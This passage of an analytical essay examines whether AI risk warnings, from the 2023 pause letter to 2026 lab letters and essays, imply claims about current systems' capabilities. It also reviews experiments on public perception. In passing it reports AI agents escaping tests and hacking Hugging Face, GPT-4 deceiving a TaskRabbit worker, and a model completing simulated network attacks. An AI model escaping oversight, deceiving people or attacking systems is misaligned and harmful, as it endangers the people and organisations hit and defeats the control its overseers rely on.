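| Nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them | Claim about what engineers know | No, since a weak system can be just as opaque |
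| Nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace us | Forecast with no date | No |
| "That point is now" | Urgency claim | Partly |

The letter opens with a general claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and the later sentence in the top row adds that today's systems are becoming systems of that kind. That sentence also supports the demand for haste. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied that the point had come. Their reasons were that the labs were racing each other and that GPT-4 was already very good. If GPT-4 was less good than they thought, their case for acting in 2023 was weaker, but their case for independent review at some point was just as strong.

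They could have asked for the same pause while claiming less, by pointing out that GPT-4 was plainly better than its predecessor, that nobody knew how much better the next model would be, and that there were no agreed rules for checking it. That argument relies on the pace of improvement and uncertainty about the next model, so it would hold up even if GPT-4 turned out to be a poor substitute for a person in almost every job.

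### Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell object

The letter's evidence for "human-competitive" is in footnote 3. It cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by a team at Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, and OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4. The linguist Emily Bender mocked the footnote on Twitter, dismissing the first document as speculative fiction and the second as advertising copy.

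That is harsh, but she had found a very clear example of what Vinsel complained about. People who feared a product had taken their estimate of its power from the firm that sold it and from that firm's main investor. This was partly excusable, because few outsiders had been able to test GPT-4 for more than a week, and a company can report its product's exam results accurately even if it profits from them. Still, the letter's drafters could have added "according to its makers".

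Bender had a second reason to be annoyed. Footnote 1 of the letter lists research that supposedly shows the risks of human-competitive AI, and the first item is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell quoted earlier). But that paper is about programs that produce fluent text without understanding it, and about readers who wrongly assume that something behind the text does understand.

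The four replied in a statement published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They object to language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems and anthropomorphizes them". They argue that it makes people believe a sentient being is behind the text and trust ChatGPT too readily, and that it directs blame at the software when the people who built it are accountable.

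This is a strong objection to the word "minds". The letter gives no evidence that GPT-4 has a mind, and nothing the signatories ask for depends on its having one. The objection is weaker against "human-competitive at general tasks", because a program can match people at an exam or a coding exercise without having a mind. To refute that claim, a critic would have to show that GPT-4 did worse than people at those tasks, and the statement contains no such argument.

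Gebru and her colleagues also go too far in saying that the letter addresses none of the harms AI is already doing. One of the harms they list is the explosion of synthetic media. The letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth, and it calls for watermarks to help people distinguish real media from synthetic. The four critics specifically say they agree with the watermark recommendation.

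Other criticisms of the letter are easy to confuse with this one. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes Margaret Mitchell telling Reuters that the letter treats "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promotes a narrative that benefits the institute's supporters. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* lists the long-term danger under speculative harms and says such worries have "sucked up the oxygen". These complaints are about who gains from the letter and what it distracts people from. Critics who call a warning speculative are objecting to what it says about the future, while "inflated" normally refers to what it says about the present. A warning can be either one without being the other. For example, the pause letter's questions about being outnumbered and replaced are speculative but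 don't inflate anything.

### What the institute said about hype

The Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) on the same day as the DAIR statement. One of the questions is "Doesn't your letter just fuel AI hype?"

Nine days after the letter, the institute said that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", and called this an extremely important development in itself. It could have answered instead that its warning was about GPT-4's successors and would stand even if GPT-4 were overrated. The letter had said only that systems were "becoming" human-competitive at "general tasks", although "a very wide variety of tasks" is slightly easier to defend than "general tasks".

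In the same answer, the institute adds that many leading scientists think artificial general intelligence is achievable, that the labs are trying to build it, and that the institute assumes it will come sooner than many expected. It then concedes, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." In context, "this" refers to the assumption about artificial general intelligence. The institute was admitting that it might be wrong about the future, although the question was at least partly about its description of the present.

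For readers who still think artificial general intelligence is hype, the FAQ gives three examples of harm or potential harm from existing systems. The examples support quite different claims.

- Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could propose novel toxic weapons. That was a specialised program, which tells us nothing about how clever GPT-4 was, and nobody made the substances.
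- OpenAI had reported that GPT-4, with prompting, tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. This is a genuine level claim, about one small deception.
- A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot needs very little ability to do harm in this way. This is the kind of danger Marcus had in mind when he signed.

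The last example is the institute's best reply to someone who thinks the technology is rubbish. But it supports rules for chatbots already in use, and the institute stressed that its pause would not affect systems already on the market.

### Two statements that make no level claim

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, along with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date and mentioned no existing system. Signatories only had to believe that there was some risk and that reducing it was important. Hinton, who had said that month that the models were very close to surpassing human intelligence, could therefore sign the same statement as someone who thought the models were hopeless.

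The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the extinction risk to "advanced, future AI systems", whereas "AI" alone could have included ChatGPT. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, says we need to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb". That would be an odd comparison if he thought the equivalent of the bomb already existed.

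The press release does claim more than the statement in other ways. Its headline says that the risk of extinction from AI is "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared the priority of the risks, not their size, and a government can sensibly give two risks equal priority when one is smaller but cheaper to reduce. Hendrycks also lists "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, next to misinformation and malicious use. Misinformation needs only a fluent chatbot, but it is unclear which system of 2023 was about to disempower anyone. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) found to be more than twice as long as the statement, calls the risks of AI "important and urgent". As the arithmetic of starting early showed, a claim of urgency can be true even when present systems are feeble.

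The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, also avoids saying that current systems are powerful. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. A short paragraph of context says that building superintelligence within ten years is the "stated goal" of many leading AI companies. This describes what the companies want, and calling for a ban on pursuing that goal doesn't imply that their current systems are powerful. In 2023, the institute had said that GPT-4 was competitive with people. Two and a half years later, after several much better models had come out, it asked for far more while claiming nothing about what AI could do.

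Its supporters said more in their own words. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on the institute's website), quotes Bengio as saying that frontier systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". A forecast that near implies a fairly high opinion of current systems, or of their rate of improvement. The release also says that "leading AI experts believe" superintelligence is less than ten years away, which reads like a report of consensus. Some do believe this, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task.

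Bengio's milestone is also much lower than the one in the statement, because it requires AI to outdo most people at most mental tasks, not everybody at nearly all of them. A reader who confuses the two will think that he expects superintelligence in a few years, which he doesn't say here.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. Nolan (2026) describes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request that the US government help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not call for a slowdown yet.

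Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter on his blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. One sentence in it is about how capable AI is now. It says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Taken literally, this is only a claim about what the companies believe could be close, but the signatories include people who run those companies or lead their research. When Amodei reports what leading AI companies believe, he is partly reporting his own belief, so he can't easily disown the claim as someone else's.

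If today's systems are close to automating AI research, they must already do a large share of it or be improving at it very fast. The letter doesn't say which, and gives no figures. It also says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Someone unimpressed by current AI could agree with both statements, since they are about people rather than AI systems. The letter doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier, which was the most dramatic evidence anyone had about present systems.

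Soares went through the letter clause by clause and made nearly the opposite objection to Gebru's, that it understates the danger. He suspects the public will take "address emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of their enclosures and hack other companies, while many signatories mean future AI that improves itself and replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it because it allows people with different views to sign. Still, I think Soares is right that readers can't tell from it whether the people who know the systems best are worried about current models or future ones.

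Individual signatories were often less guarded. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that, at the current pace, new models that significantly raise the consequences of misuse arrive "every couple of weeks". This is a claim about the pace of change, but it also implies that current models are already powerful. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that there ought to be a plan.

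OpenAI's official endorsement was more cautious than either. In it, OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. The pause letter had quoted almost the same phrase from OpenAI in 2023 and answered it with "now". Altman spoke more loosely on a podcast. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that pacing may be needed to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". He was tentative about the need for pacing, but his phrase "these new capability levels" implies that the levels have arrived or are just about to. Claims about capability levels often appear in noun phrases like this one, and a reader who checks only the verbs will miss them.

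### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. He said outright that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. This explanation requires current models to be good at AI research.

He was more restrained about the Hugging Face attack. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a swarm of more capable agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. That warning is conditional, but he also feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

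Amodei's date is so near that present systems must already be strong. If the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest reported figure for time horizons, it doubles 1.7 times in six months and 3.3 times in twelve. The agents of September 2026 would then already have to be between a third and a tenth of the way to taking over the internet. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a unit for measuring that ability and a swarm can also grow by adding agents. But Amodei can't defend this forecast by saying that he was talking about systems nobody has built, because if the agents that attacked Hugging Face were a hundred times too weak, his date would be wrong by a year or more at that rate.

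In his essay he also comments on the pause letter, saying that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying the risks of misaligned AI on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In July 2023 he had testified to the US Senate about dangers that he expected within a few years. So the head of a large AI company thinks GPT-4 was much less dangerous than the Future of Life Institute implied. He and the institute could both be right in a narrow sense, because answering exam questions as well as a person is a different ability from carrying out a plan, and the institute's phrase "general tasks" doesn't distinguish between them.

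Amodei needs current models to be capable for a reason that the 2023 signatories didn't have. He thinks extra time would be useful because today's models are good enough to learn from, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If they were as limited as LeCun believes, researchers who spent an extra year or two studying them would learn much less about the systems that matter. The claim that current AI is strong therefore supports both his warning that the danger is near and his case for delay. It is also an attractive claim for a company to make about its product, and earlier in the essay he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

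By November he was making an even broader claim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) introduced five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In it, he wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". He doesn't name the domains in that passage or say which humans he means. The claim may well be true of competition mathematics but not of plumbing. As a description of current AI, it is bolder than the 2023 phrase "human-competitive at general tasks" and about as vague.

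In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to "writing most of the code at major AI companies". He is describing both the models' current level and their rate of progress, and an auditor with access to the companies could check both. But the share of code that models write measures how much the companies use them, and a firm can let a model write 90% of its code while its engineers still make most of the difficult decisions.

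### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Also in September 2026, 22 researchers, including Bengio, Hinton, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper about what would happen if AI took over AI research. The research organisation GovAI published a summary that separates claims about the present from claims about the future more clearly than any of the letters do.

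Its claims about the explosion all use the word "could". For example, it says that automated research could compress years of progress into months, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of researchers where thousands work today. It gives dates and sources for what it says about present systems. Anthropic reported that by August AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

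The attribution improves on footnote 3, but the figures still come from the companies that sell the systems, and at least one employee of each company co-wrote the paper.

Going from 1% to 26% in five months takes 4.7 doublings, or about one a month. At that pace the share would have passed 100% in October, so growth has to slow, and the level where it stops can't be predicted from the fast early part of the curve. The 26% figure is therefore a reasonable claim about the share in August but a poor basis for a forecast. If the remaining work consists of choosing what to study and judging whether the results mean anything, the share could stay well below 100% for years.

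OpenAI's claim that its agents "routinely" completed tasks that take days in September is harder to interpret, because by the company's own estimates they were still failing at most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Both can be true if "routinely" means often in absolute terms, since a company that runs thousands of agents will see many long tasks succeed every week even if most of them fail. A policymaker reading the summary would probably imagine more reliable agents than that.

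None of this refutes the claim that progress might accelerate enormously if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, with copies working in parallel. That claim could hold whether the share this August was 26% or 6%. The lower figure would affect the advice that heads of government "urgently need" to prepare, because the urgency rests on full automation being a few years away.

### A warning about a finished model

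Letters and essays about the future can warn of danger without saying how capable current systems are, but a developer that warns about its own new model can't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access to it. This was a claim about an existing model, so an accusation that Anthropic overrated current AI could be true.

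Altman called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor and had an obvious interest in saying so, but the charge is reasonable on its face, because a company that describes its product as too powerful to sell freely is also describing it as powerful. The description could still be true, just as a car advertised as reaching 200 miles an hour may really go that fast. Newport also doubted the announcement, but people outside the company can check doubts like his by testing the model, which they can't do with forecasts about 2036.

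The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. This is good evidence for a claim about how capable current systems are, because the evaluator had no commercial stake in the result and the model sometimes finished a long attack without a person taking over.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Even 7% is alarming for some purposes, because an attacker with that chance per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. At 30% per attempt, the chance is 97%. Both calculations assume that nobody notices the earlier failures and shuts the attacker out, which a simulation can't settle. A real company may have staff who spot an intrusion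 at step 9 and disconnect the machine.

We also can't tell from the result whether Mythos was a leap. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 93% of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, and one that succeeded 96% of the time would finish nearly three in ten. In real attempts, steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the example shows how a small improvement in reliability can look like a new ability when the test counts only complete attacks. Someone who called Mythos an ordinary step forward and someone who called it frightening could both be describing it accurately.

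The test also doesn't cover everything Anthropic claimed. The more impressive part of the announcement was about discovering unknown flaws in widely used software, which is a different task from working through a simulated network. And no test result can show why Anthropic announced the model the way it did, so the test does little to settle Altman's charge about marketing.

Newport is sceptical about powerful AI but still criticises the companies. His *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* discusses the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into a company. He calls OpenAI's conduct negligent and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. This warning about current systems depends on the agents having been capable enough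 to carry out the break-in, and it makes no claim about what their successors will do.

### "We cannot rule it out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest of OpenAI's capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has promised to add safeguards or stop.

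"Cannot rule out" means that the tests hadn't shown that Astra lacked critical abilities, not that Astra has them. The model may be very strong, or the tests may be too weak or too few to give a clear answer.

Ruling out a rare success takes a lot of testing. If a model fails a task n times in a row, and the attempts are independent, the highest success rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 20 failures, that upper limit is 14%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 straight failures, and nobody is likely to run the test 300 times for an attack that would take human experts weeks. Even 300 failures would show only that the model failed with the tools and instructions the testers gave it, and someone else might get better results from the same model.

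Still, "cannot rule out" implies something about the current model. OpenAI could presumably have ruled out critical cyber abilities for the model behind the original ChatGPT in an afternoon. When a developer says it can no longer do so, it implies that its model passes, or comes close to passing, the easier tests that earlier models failed. This is a claim about the model's current abilities, but a much weaker one than saying that the model can do what the threshold describes. An accurate headline would have been that OpenAI had a strong model but didn't know how strong it was.

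On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI had been unsure in August, and a critic could then have accused it of turning its own ignorance into publicity. Now it was claiming that a finished model had crossed a threshold it had set itself, and it owed the public the same kind of evidence that the AI Security Institute had supplied for Mythos.

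## What do audiences infer about current systems from a warning?

OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical level, so anyone who concluded that Astra was powerful was taking the company at its word. Critics have a more interesting case against warnings that mention no existing model. Such a warning can leave its audience with a false belief about the chatbots on sale even if every sentence in it is true. The speaker may well have foreseen this, and may even benefit from it.

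In ordinary conversation, people often infer things that the speaker hasn't said. Suppose a waiter truthfully tells you that nobody has been ill from the oysters today. You will probably avoid them. He didn't say that anyone was ill yesterday, but you infer it because you wonder why else he would mention it.

### "Why tell me this now?"

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He called what the waiter conveyed an implicature, which is something a listener reasonably infers from a remark although the words do not state it. Grice thought people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, so they expect each other to say enough, have evidence for what they say and stay relevant. When a remark seems pointless, the listener looks for a point the speaker could be making.

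Suppose the head of an AI company tells a parliamentary committee that AI systems could, within a decade, shut down a national power grid. A member of the committee might reason like this:

1. She has told us that this could happen within ten years.
2. She must think it is worth our time this week, though she could have said it last year.
3. It would be worth our time this week if she had just seen something alarming.
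4. She can tell that we will think so, and she hasn't corrected us.
5. So she means that her systems are already getting close.

The third step is the weak one. The warning might be relevant this week because securing the grid takes ten years, or because the committee is about to vote on a bill. If the member knows of a reason like that, he has much less cause to conclude anything about current systems. If he doesn't, he has to guess the reason, and he could easily guess that it is a product everyone is talking about.

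Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. The waiter can add "or on any other day", and the company head can add "I do not mean today's systems, which couldn't do any of this." We can therefore check whether a warning depends on a claim about current systems or the listener has read that claim into it. Amodei could hardly have added such a disclaimer to his warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, because the date he gave was so near.

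Critics can accept all this and still complain that people who give warnings seldom disclaim what those warnings imply about current systems. The complaint is serious if the silence is deliberate. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has argued that deliberately misleading someone with a true sentence is generally no better morally than lying to them.

### Marcus's complaint about OpenAI

In *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?*, an interview with David Marchese for The New York Times Magazine, Gary Marcus said it was misleading for OpenAI to put out a statement about the risks of AGI, "inviting the inference that what they have has something to do with" AGI.

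He didn't name the statement, but he probably meant *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023 and which contains the "at some point" remark that the pause letter quoted. He can't have meant the one-sentence statement on extinction, which came out at the end of May 2023, because the interview was already out by 3 May, when Virag (2023) recommended it in *The Productivity Paradox*.

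Marcus used the same phrase about a boast. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, Altman posted some of its pictures with the comment "A.G.I. is gonna be wild." Readers would naturally wonder what the pictures had to do with AGI, and conclude that DALL-E 2 was at least a step towards it. A company's promise can therefore produce the same belief about its product as a warning can. Marcus says that Altman later backed down, and by December was admitting that these systems have trouble with the truth. In a sense this cancelled the implication, but it came months later, and many people who saw the pictures probably missed it.

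How misleading OpenAI's statement was depends on what people inferred from it. Those who concluded that ChatGPT was AGI were wrong, but those who concluded that OpenAI thought its language models were leading to AGI were right. Marcus would still object because he thinks language models lead away from AGI, but he would then be disputing a claim about the path to AGI that OpenAI sincerely believed.

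Marcus also thinks people need little encouragement to overestimate chatbots. In the 1960s people confided in Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords, and he says the same thing is happening with ChatGPT. If he is right, a careless warning could easily mislead people. It would also be hard to tell how much the warning contributed, since they would be inclined to overestimate the chatbot anyway.

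### A warning as evidence from an insider

A warning can be evidence about current systems whatever the speaker meant by it, just as spots on a child's skin are evidence of measles. Developers see their models before the public does, so if they are more likely to give warnings when those models are strong, a warning is some evidence that they have a strong one.

How strongly a warning suggests that a developer has a strong unreleased model depends on how often developers with weak models also give warnings. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to have a strong unreleased model or a weak one. Developers with strong models warn 60% of the time, and those with weak models warn 40% of the time. Out of 100 developers of each kind, 60 with strong models and 40 with weak ones will warn, so a warning raises the probability that the developer has a strong model from 50% to only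 60%.

The table varies these invented figures. The listener starts at 50% in every row.

| Firms with strong models that warn | Firms with weak models that warn | Chance that a firm that warns has a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, firms with weak models warn more, perhaps because they need the publicity. A listener who believed this should think less of a firm's models after hearing its warning. This is a slight problem for the claim that warnings are just marketing. As more people accept that claim, warnings should become less effective as marketing, because they can work only on people who haven't heard the claim or don't believe it.

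Repeated warnings can mislead people even if the first one was informative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm has a strong model, and one warning raises that to 60%. If the listener treats five warnings from the firm as independent evidence, they will end up 88% sure. But a firm that has decided to talk about danger will keep talking about it, so the later warnings add very little evidence.

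A company's actions can be better evidence of how capable its model is than its statements. A company loses sales when it holds a model back from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A company with a mediocre model has less reason to accept that loss, though it might consider the publicity worth it.

This kind of evidence also limits what a disclaimer can do. A developer who says "I do not mean today's systems" cancels the implicature that the warning applies to current systems, but the fact that the developer gave a warning is still evidence, and a listener may reasonably wonder what prompted it. The disclaimer is also evidence, and its value depends on how often a developer with a very strong model would say the same thing.

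### How GPT-2 became "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the language model that Carlini later called a bumbling fool. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version, because people might use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called this limited release an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

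The post didn't use the word "dangerous", and it openly described GPT-2's faults. The model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Getting a good sample took a few tries. Even on popular subjects such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus, only about half the samples were reasonable, and on technical subjects the model could do badly.

The claim that OpenAI's model was too dangerous to release appeared in headlines almost immediately. The Guardian's headline, as reproduced in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, kept the words "may be". The next day, the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) left them out and described "unstoppable quantities of fabricated news". "Unstoppable" wasn't in OpenAI's post either. Further down, the article quoted OpenAI's admission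 about needing several tries, so a reader who finished it would have had a fairer picture than one who saw only the headline. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* used nearly the same phrase. By November the phrase had become almost a name for the model, and when OpenAI released the full version, the security company Sophos ran the headline *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019).

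The headline writers had some excuse, because OpenAI had also claimed that GPT-2's text was of "unprecedented quality" and that its samples felt "close to human quality". Both are claims about how capable the model already was. Reporters may have heard stronger language from OpenAI's staff as well. But the decision to withhold the model probably implied more than anything in the post, since people usually withhold something because they know it is dangerous. OpenAI said it wasn't sure, and wanted to give other researchers time to discuss the implications before many groups had such a model. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether a company is holding a model back because it is unsure or because it is certain.

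The headlines also narrowed the subject, since "too dangerous to release" describes only GPT-2. OpenAI was concerned about large language models in general, which it said were becoming easier to steer, so its warning was partly about GPT-2's successors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*, the media reaction was overblown, while other people accused OpenAI of self-promotion. Both complaints may be fair, because OpenAI wrote a careful post, but withholding the full model it had just praised was newsworthy.

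### What the experiments measured

The GPT-2 case shows how journalists handled one warning, but not what their readers came to believe. We found no experiment that gave people a warning about future AI and then asked them what today's systems can do. The closest of several similar experiments is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025).

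Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only their content differed.

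Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among people who had read the headlines about existential risk than in the control group. The P values are adjusted for the study's many hypotheses, and a small one means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Experiment and scale | Existential harms | Immediate harms |
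|---|---|---|
| First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) |
| Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 (P = 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 (P = 0.25) | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |

An effect of 0.28 would result if 28 in every hundred people raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. But the question covers anything AI "will cause", so a participant could raise her rating because of what she now expects in 2040 without thinking any better of ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that the question combined how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, and they asked about those separately in the later experiments.

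The ratings for immediate harms, such as the bias and misinformation that AI systems were already causing in 2024, may be more revealing. If headlines about extinction make people think that current AI is more powerful, we might expect these ratings to rise too. They rose a little in the first experiment, and in the third the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Reading five headlines may therefore change beliefs about present systems, but probably only slightly. Some of the change could also come from reading anything about AI, since the control group read nothing. The second experiment included a question about AI's "perceived power", which sounds more directly relevant, but the main article doesn't report the answers.

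Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction draws people's concern away from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (adjusted P = 0.051), but the third experiment did not replicate this. The results count against the distraction argument as applied to the public, but Kayser-Bril's version was about politicians, whom the experiments didn't study. Concern about present harms is also a different question from how capable people think AI is, because someone can worry about biased hiring software while greatly overestimating what it can do.

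Other studies show that warnings can change people's minds about the risk itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from his book and Greg Kestin, a physicist, offered counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that future AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

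These people had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker, so the size of the change is weak evidence about other audiences. The contrast between newcomers and experts is more interesting, though these "experts" were rating their knowledge of the arguments about AI risk, not of how AI works. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If warnings also affect beliefs about current systems, the effect is probably largest among newcomers who also know little about what those systems can do.

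A larger study, reported in *Paper Summary*, surveyed 500 American and Dutch residents in ten groups of 50 and showed each group a different news item or video about AI risk. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item. These figures measure awareness of the danger, which can rise without changing people's opinions of current chatbots.

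Gebru and her colleagues complained that describing AI in human terms misleads people. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested this by giving people texts that described AI in more or less human terms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' views about, for example, whether people might lose control of AI or who is responsible when it does harm. This is mildly reassuring about words like "minds", but the experiment tested a single reading, and the complaint was about years of exposure.

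Warnings can also easily be blamed for beliefs that people already hold. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of Americans in which the median estimate was that AGI was two years away, excluding those who thought it would never come. The same people put human-level AI five years away, though the two terms mean roughly the same thing, so many of them were probably guessing. To someone who expects AGI in two years, a warning that AI "could within a decade" do something terrible is a fairly cautious forecast, if taken literally.

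Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show some people a warning about AI in 2036, then ask everyone how often a current model completes a programming task that takes a person four hours. Half the warnings could be attributed to a developer and half to a retired professor, and some copies could add "this does not apply to today's systems." If the developer's warning raised people's guesses more than the professor's, and the disclaimer brought them back down, critics would have good evidence that the implicature is real and that warners could easily prevent it.

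### Do warnings bring in investment?

Critics worry about how warnings affect investors as well as the public. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss risk in public, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors argued, among other things, that such talk encourages nations to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

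Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, most of them philosophers, replied in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that they know of no evidence that talk of extinction caused investment in AI to soar. They agree that investment soared, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made investors excited about AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about it. They add that even if warnings did attract money, some of it could go towards dealing with present harms.

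One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has an interest in showing that warnings don't enrich AI companies. That is a reason to check the argument, which anyone can do by looking at the dates.

The dates mostly support it. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. So more than a third of the coverage already used that language before the boom, when investors were putting far less money into AI.

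Swoboda and his co-authors are right that the evidence is missing, but they haven't shown that warnings had no effect. ChatGPT could have started the boom and warnings could have added to it. The reply also doesn't cover the years before 2023, when fear of AI helped to justify founding OpenAI.

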